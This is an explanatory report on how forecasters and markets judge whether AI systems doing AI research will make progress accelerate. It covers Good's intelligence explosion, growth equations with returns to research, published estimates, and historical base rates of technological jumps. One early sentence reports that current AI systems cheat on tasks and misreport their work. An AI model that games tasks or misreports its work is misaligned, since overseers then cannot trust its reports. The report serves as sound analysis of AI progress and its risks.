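# Will AI Progress Accelerate Once AI Improves Itself? How Forecasters and Markets Form Their Expectations

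## What is being forecast, and why is it harder than extending a trend?

AI companies use AI systems to write code, run experiments and check results when developing the next generation of systems. Forecasters disagree about how this affects the pace of progress. Some expect the trend of recent years to continue, with AI as one more tool sustaining it. Others expect each generation to help produce the next one sooner, so that progress keeps accelerating. Share prices, company valuations and perhaps interest rates depend in part on which group is right.

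### From Good's machine to AI research assistants

The basic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

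In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that a machine more intelligent than any human would be better than humans at designing machines. It could therefore design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. Since humans designed it, it could design something more intelligent than itself. The same would hold for its successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines would follow.

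These steps don't determine how long the sequence takes. Each design could take twice as long as the one before, or add half as much. The claim that progress will be fast needs a separate argument, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In a later version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the designers are programs running on the computers they improve, and computing speed doubles with every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers says physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but the sum shows that a shortening cycle can produce many of them in a short time. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. None had appeared by then, but the philosopher David Thorstad still counts Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist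 Stuart Russell among the argument's defenders.

Good's argument starts from a machine that beats every human at everything. Today's companies already use weaker systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The paper adds that such systems still cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at some jobs altogether.

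People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for this loop but mean different things by it. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies apply it to any feedback from AI into better models, and others only to AI that does the whole job alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the strict definition, with no human intervention. Unless qualified, the term here covers any process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems that then help more, whether or not people still take part. Recursive self-improvement in this sense has been happening for years, as researchers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. An intelligence explosion is much more extreme, a self-sustaining acceleration that compresses years of AI progress at the earlier pace into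 months or less.

The broad sense also suits forecasting better, because AI progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. In May, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, criticized the argument in an Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility.

### Four claims that people run together

Forecasting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, into one score. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. A progress multiplier is the current pace on such a measure divided by the pace in a stated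 earlier period. A multiplier of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did in the earlier period.

People argue that AI progress is fast, that it is speeding up, that AI causes the speed-up, and that the speed-up sustains itself. Each claim after the first needs additional evidence.

Chan and colleagues note that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks that take a few seconds. That is fast progress, but it doesn't show whether the pace changed along the way, because a steady exponential can fit any two points. To show a speed-up, you have to compare two rates. Chan and colleagues do this when they observe that METR's time horizons at first doubled about every seven months, and have doubled about every three months since 2024.

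A measured speed-up can have causes other than AI, or appear even when little has changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of frontier AI companies and finds growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, so as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moves towards Anthropic's even if neither company speeds up. Capability scores can also overstate a speed-up. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case part of the multiplier comes from a slow baseline.

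An experiment can provide better evidence than a trend that AI is the cause of faster progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, the difference in models probably caused the speed-up. But the pilot tested only one task, and it cannot show that any laboratory's overall pace has changed.

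Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. METR's pilot compared two AI models, so it measures the difference in uplift between them rather than uplift itself. Uplift can be much larger than the speedup in a laboratory's overall progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The progress multiplier for the same period was 1.9. METR treats the staff's answers as very weak evidence, but even accurate answers would not contradict the lower figure. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that where the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only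 twice as fast.

The last claim is that the speed-up sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in the inputs from outside the loop, chiefly human researchers and computing power for training. Economists measure the strength of the loop by the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

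Two responses to METR's November findings show how much this claim can differ from the previous one. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards an early date for the full automation of AI research but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards. He argued that a doubling of pace without a shortage of computing power refutes the view that such shortages limit progress immediately, but that they could still limit it later. Davidson seems right to separate the two questions, because how soon AI can do all the research and what happens to the pace after that are separate unknowns, and most of the new evidence concerns the date.

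### Why past data help so little

A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates progress, so that the old trend no longer predicts new data. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to several years of ECI scores. The error band around the line accounts for the scatter seen so far, but not for the chance that the trend will stop holding. The forecaster cannot estimate that chance from the past scores, because those scores could be the same whether or not a regime change is coming.

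Years without a jump in AI progress are evidence that one is unlikely, but they may not all count equally. Suppose ten years pass without a jump. A forecaster who gave a jump a 20% chance every year gave that run an 11% probability, while one who said 2% gave it 82%. If all ten years count equally, the run favours the lower figure by nearly 8 to 1. But if the trigger is AI doing a large share of AI research, years in which it did almost none are weak evidence. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. On that view, there has been little time yet in which the absence of a jump would be strong evidence.

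The speed of a new regime is even harder to forecast. Chan and colleagues concede that existing estimates of r may be too high because they come from a period when computing power grew quickly. They also concede that economists have checked the underlying growth models against rates of a few per cent a year. Growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

A change in the pace of progress is also hard to recognize when it begins. During the first year, it looks much like a lucky run, or like a single good idea that raises scores once without changing the pace afterward. With so few data points, the choice of method strongly affects the estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's multiplier for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

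### A forecast with two regimes

A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each regime as well as the pace of progress within it. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the next twelve months bring one year's usual progress and a 20% chance that they bring five years' worth. The most likely outcome and the median are both one year's progress, but the mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 years, which the forecaster considers impossible.

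Real outcomes scatter, so let the ordinary regime have a standard deviation of a quarter of a year and the fast one a standard deviation of a full year. Now all three summaries differ. These are the results for several weights on the fast regime, in years of usual progress:

| Chance of the fast regime | Most likely value | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
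| 45% | 1.0 | 1.33 | 2.8 |
| 55% | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The most likely value stays the same even when the fast regime is more likely than not, because fast outcomes are spread over a wide range while ordinary ones cluster near 1. The median barely changes until the probability of the fast regime approaches one half, then jumps. Only the mean rises steadily with that probability. Two forecasters with medians of 1.01 and 1.08 therefore seem to agree, even though they differ tenfold on how likely the fast regime is. The mean can also mislead. In the 20% row, the chance of an outcome between 1.5 and 3 years is about 2%, so a forecaster who reports the mean of 1.8 as "what I expect" is describing a year that will almost certainly not happen.

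Scoring such forecasts is slow because a year without a jump is only weak evidence. Someone who starts out trusting the 2% and the 20% forecaster equally should favour the 2% forecaster by only about 55 to 45 after one such year. A jump would favour the 20% forecaster by 10 to 1. Small yearly chances also add up. At a constant 20% a year, the probability of a jump within four years is 59%, even though a jump is unlikely in any single year.

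### Who forms the expectations

AI laboratories have the most information about AI progress. Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and it knows its own computing budgets, failed experiments and staffing. But it also has conflicting reasons to want a particular answer believed. Rapid progress attracts investors and recruits, and supports the call for a slower industry that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September. Slower progress keeps the company below its own safety thresholds. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought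 more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside forecasters, among them academics, research groups and people on forecasting platforms, work mostly from released models and published tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR had access inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and saw scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that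 Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Outside readers therefore have little means of checking METR's judgement. Forecasters who are believed gain reputation, funding and influence over policy, and a warning can bring these benefits years before anyone can score it. The division between outside forecasters and AI developers is also not strict, since Chan and Winter's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

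Investors see company accounts, customers' spending and whatever the other two groups publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing for its stock market debut, so the assessment reached buyers of shares as well as safety researchers. Investors gain by keeping quiet while they are still buying, but once they hold the shares they gain when others come to agree with them. Either way, they lose money when they are wrong, which is the usual reason for taking prices seriously as forecasts.

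Market prices have to be interpreted before they can be used as forecasts. Bond markets provide a real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so 5% interest with 3% expected inflation is a real rate of 2%. The real rate may rise if people expect to be much richer soon, but it also moves for many unrelated reasons. A share price can be used to calculate an implied probability, the chance of an outcome that would justify the price, given a stated model of what the share would be worth in each outcome. For example, if a share would be worth $100 under the old trend and $300 after a take-off in progress, a price of $140 implies a 20% chance of take-off, ignoring discounting and risk. If the share would instead be worth $500 after take-off, the same price implies a 10% chance.

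## Under what conditions would AI research by AI speed itself up?

When AI does AI research, better software adds research labour, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Economists already had an equation for comparing the two.

### The growth equation

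Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. At first the available computers can run only one researcher, and doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, it also takes two months, and the pace stays the same. Progress slows if it takes six papers, which is three months' work for two researchers, and accelerates if it takes three, which they can write in a month and a half. So progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

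The economist Charles Jones published the general version in 1995. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much research AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, rather than by 2. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling A cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was.

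With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this equation keeps slowing. A can grow at a steady rate only if L grows just fast enough for L^λ to cancel out A^(−β). Each doubling of L then brings λ/β doublings of A, and this ratio is r, the returns to research.

Now let AI do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, a fixed stock of computers C can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

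growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the exponent on A is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, each improvement slows the next one down.

### Three worked cases

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2, and the first doubling takes six months. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. The doublings take 6 months, 5.6 months, 5.2 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. In the model, software therefore reaches infinity after roughly seven and a half years. This is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate some time before then.

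The acceleration is very gradual at first. The second doubling takes only 12 days less than the first, a difference nobody could detect in real data. The pace doubles after 3.7 years, by which time software has improved about a thousandfold.

If β is 0.75 instead, r falls to 0.8. Software still improves without limit, but each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last.

The third case returns to a β of 0.5 but adds a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, E. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight, so that the research input is L^0.5 × E^0.5. Raising this to the power of 0.6 gives AI labour an exponent of 0.3. That halves r to 0.6, so progress slows down instead of accelerating as it did without E.

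| Case | r | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.6 months | 3 months | 3.7 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.7 months | 17 months | 8.3 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, half share for fixed compute | 0.6 | 6.9 months | 24 months | 10.1 years |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. With λ at 1 and β at 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the model diverges after 4.6 years rather than 7.5 because AI researchers no longer hinder each other's work.

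A value of r below 1 doesn't have to mean slow progress either. Forethought considers a case in which full automation has already cut the first doubling to one month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Over all five doublings, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, perhaps about as fast as the best AI systems improve today with the help of growing computing power.

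### Estimating r from past research

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but r is easier to estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn against putting much weight on this estimate and rely more on Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, which uses the number of researchers in the field as the research input.

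Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects further estimates, including one for language models:

| Field | Central r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
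| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | not given | Forethought |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but many of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Forethought puts r for AI software at about 1 to 4, partly because efficiency figures don't capture entirely new capabilities or improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers this range to 0.5 to 2 because growing computing power may have inflated the estimates. Forethought made both adjustments by judgement rather than measurement.

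The estimate of r depends as much on the choice of research input as on the choice of field. Tadepalli estimates that AI software efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year. Staff at frontier laboratories doubled about 1.24 times a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. If computing power for experiments also counts as an input, inputs doubled about 1.66 times a year and r falls to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only 23% a year, which gives an r of 4.4. This last figure seems the least informative because most of those people don't work on frontier models, although laboratories do use ideas published elsewhere. The choice between the first two figures depends on how much AI research relies on computing power.

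### Can more AI researchers make up for scarce computing power?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took the rest. If AI labour became abundant while the number of chips stayed the same, researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

The half-share case above assumes that labour can replace computing power to a moderate degree. Economists measure that degree with the elasticity of substitution. At 0 the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, at 1 they behave as in the half-share case, and above 1 research is possible with either input alone. Suppose AI labour grows a hundredfold, computing power stays fixed, and the two start out equally important. At an elasticity of 0, research input doesn't grow at all. At 0.5 it roughly doubles, at 1 it grows tenfold, and at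 2.5 it grows more than thirtyfold.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research computing as the input, and −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted the number of frontier-scale experiments a laboratory could run. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

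The two results describe different kinds of research. If small experiments are informative enough, better software lets the same chips run more useful experiments, because each one needs less computing power. Effective computing power for experiments then grows along with A, λ returns to 0.6, and the first worked case accelerates again. Forethought supports this view by noting that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if the experiments that matter have to be about as large as the latest models, more efficient software doesn't make room for more of them, because those models grow to use whatever chips are available.

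Past progress somewhat supports the pessimistic view. According to Tadepalli, Hans Gundlach and colleagues explained a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed 2,700-fold, leaving only about 2.6-fold from changes that would have helped at any scale. Dividing that remainder by the growth in laboratory staff gives an r of about 0.1. This is probably too low as a forecast, because today's chips can already train very large models, and researchers could keep finding changes that help at that scale. But it suggests that the other estimates could be much too high.

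### How long does each turn of the loop take?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next, but in practice someone has to design, train and test a new system first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and shows that including it changes how the growth model can behave.

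If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of turns can take place before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so software can't reach infinity by then, however large the gains are. For example, if software starts at a level of 10 and each turn adds the square of the current level, three turns take it to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the level stays finite. It can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many turns to fit into a finite period.

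Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case. Here the term means years of progress compressed into months, which doesn't require the infinite case. The minimum generation time still matters because it limits how much the pace can increase. Suppose that in the first worked case each generation doubles the level of software. If a generation can't take less than a month, the limit takes effect only after 26 doublings, more than six years in. If it can't take less than three months, acceleration ends after ten doublings, when progress is only twice as fast as it was originally.

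Training frontier models has often taken months, so a minimum generation time of months is plausible. Forethought replies that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to save time. With a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, it could train a model three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. The laboratory could also improve a model's tools and instructions without retraining it. Ord agrees that generation times could fall a long way, but doubts that they could keep falling. Changes to the tools take seconds, but they are a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains from them would probably run out if the model stayed the same.

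In Ord's preferred picture, progress first accelerates as machines replace people and the generation time falls, then settles into much faster exponential growth, and finally levels off as software approaches some limit.

He also points out that A measures efficiency in these models. They describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and some abilities could lag behind. Measures of capability have a related problem, since a time horizon could in principle become infinite just because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

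### What if AI can do only some of the research?

Setting L equal to C × A also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. In this model, AI can improve in efficiency, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, or in capability, meaning the share of tasks it can perform at all.

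Progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, automating half of them could raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% raises that limit to about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the number of chips is fixed and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow, so the same labour is spread across more tasks.

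r has two versions, one for efficiency and one for capability, and the smaller one determines the outcome. The efficiency version is the 1.07 given above. For capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He combines this with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a capability r of 3.45, well above the threshold.

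Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Efficiency passed the threshold in 56% of draws, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws is more robust. Learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

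The capability estimate relies on little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks with measured times took people longer than four hours, and fitting the distribution from one hour upwards instead cuts the capability figure from 3.45 to about 1.4. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute described above. Adding it as a scarce input would make an explosion harder. The model also omits AI with far better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue, and such AI could make an explosion easier.

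### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's current contribution would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is easiest to follow once round the loop:

1. More research effort improves software. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, and doubling research effort doubles efficiency.
2. Better software makes models more capable. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the computing power used for training goes with about 4.5 more points on the ECI. They assume that doubling software efficiency does the same.
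3. More capable models add to research effort. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again, which takes about 15% per point.

They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling research effort would lead to a further increase in effort of a little under 50%, but AI research would speed itself up only if it led to another doubling.

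In the formula, the loop's strength is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. The 6.5 is the ECI gain from multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.7). A self-sustaining loop needs a strength of 1, so this one would have to be about 1.8 times as strong.

That conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1.89, the estimate for language models, instead of 1, the same survey answer puts the loop just above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures how much faster people work rather than how much more research gets done. Both are reasons to think the loop is weaker than this calculation implies.

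The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The paper notes that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. A company would be unlikely to allow that if the AI were of little use.

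The calibration also holds computing power fixed, although better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. Including this revenue makes the condition easier to meet, but turning money into computing power takes longer than turning ideas into software. A loop can also pass the threshold only briefly, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI may be good at optimising low-level code, for instance, but code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold.

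### Does the loop need to be 5 to 10 times stronger?

In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates a much larger shortfall. He thinks the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, but he doesn't expect runaway acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough.

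The formula from Cunningham and colleagues can produce a gap of that size. They get 1.8 by treating a fourfold gain for staff as a fourfold gain in research. If labour accounts for a third of research, which is about its share of the cost of training models, the gap grows to 5.3. If the true gain for staff is also twofold rather than fourfold, which is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the gap grows to nearly 11.

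They also describe a way to estimate the loop's strength from the share of the research budget spent on running AI. They have no data for that share, but their formula gives the share that Naam's claim would require. With an r of 1 and their range for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one, the loop's strength is between about 1 and 2 times the share. If running AI takes 10% of the budget, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to speed itself up, as Naam says. At 30%, it would have to be only about 1.7 to 3.4 times stronger.

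Naam's range is a reasonable estimate for a laboratory where AI still does a small part of the work, but that part can grow quickly. OpenAI's hundredfold increase must have started from below 1% of its research computing, since a share can't exceed 100%. If running AI can go from almost nothing to a noticeable expense in six months, a fivefold gap today is weak evidence about the gap in two years. Naam has a stronger case if the low end of the range for more capable models is right, because then even a laboratory that spent its whole research budget on running AI would only just reach the threshold. But that range comes from a 2023 analysis, which predates the coding agents that now do much of this work.

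Naam also cites evidence that OpenAI's models, working without human help, completed only 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon on this work at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes, while Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores puts it at around four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how much research AI can do alone. But the loop depends on how much time AI saves its users, and a model that needs a short correction every 15 minutes can still save them a great deal.

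Growth in AI's time horizon on real research would be more informative than its level. With the other inputs at Tadepalli's central values, capability improves fast enough for AI research to speed itself up if time horizons double at least about every 15 months. Naam reports that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. If horizons on real research had been doubling every 131 days, as on METR's tests, July should have been clearly better than average. A doubling every 15 months would barely show over such a short period, so the data are evidence against the 131-day trend but don't rule out the slower one that the model requires. Staff may also have given harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

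Noah Smith, who introduces Naam's post on his blog, is agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up AI progress. Suppose the number of people and chips keeps growing steadily. Better software adds to research effort, which improves the software further, and each addition is smaller than the last if the strength of the loop is below 1. Together, these additions multiply the long-run growth of software by 1 / (1 − strength). Growth rises by 11% to 25% at Naam's strength of 0.1 to 0.2, and more than doubles at the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues. A loop could therefore double the pace of progress, as in METR's central estimate for Anthropic, even if it would fade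 once the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

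## How often have technologies jumped off their trend?

Because estimates of the growth models' inputs vary so widely, a forecaster may prefer to start with how often an event happened in similar past cases. These cases form a reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. Someone renovating a kitchen, for instance, may learn more from how long other kitchen renovations took than from the builder's schedule.

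The main difficulty is choosing which past cases to compare AI with. AI is a technology, and there are records for many technologies. But if automated research would change how fast the whole economy grows, the only close cases may be the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry.

### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group kept updating until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. To find them, the group gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from acquaintances, online questions and a public bounty, and some came from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for a measure with usable historical data and compared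 each new data point with the earlier trend:

size of jump in years = (progress since the last point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years that actually passed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the measure jumped 95 years ahead of its trend. For exponential trends, the researchers made the same comparison with growth rates.

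They recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events, since one event can break several records. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one of these 14 jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress.

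### Superconductors and the atomic bomb

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the record for that temperature at 35 kelvin in 1986, after decades of rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the record jumped about 140 years ahead of its trend.

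Explosives give a much larger figure. Their power is usually measured by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that this number rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons. The old trend was one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take just over 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years.

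The same bomb did not clearly cause a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average including development was about $111,000. TNT itself cost around $10,500 a ton, though the comparison is rough because that price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. A forecaster who asks whether AI will jump therefore has to specify the measure.

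### What the count leaves out

The researchers went looking for jumps, so 32% is far too high as an estimate for technologies in general. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. The group examined several trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the figure too low, but this effect is probably smaller than the bias from looking for jumps.

The count also depends on which curve the researchers assumed a trend was following. They normally assumed a straight line or an exponential, which put the steamship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, the type of curve that the growth model produces when r is above 1, and this hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s. Grace found that, measured against it, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early and the warships had no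 jumps. Shipbuilders then took about forty years to build a larger ship than the Great Eastern. This is a useful precedent for anyone extrapolating an accelerating curve, because growth in ship size really did accelerate for a long time before the acceleration stopped.

The ten-year threshold is a more serious problem for AI. With one data point a year, a jump of more than ten years requires a progress multiplier above 11. The doubling of pace that METR reported at Anthropic would appear as a one-year jump, which the researchers would not have recorded. Even an intelligence explosion that packed five years of progress into six months would be a jump of only 4.5 years.

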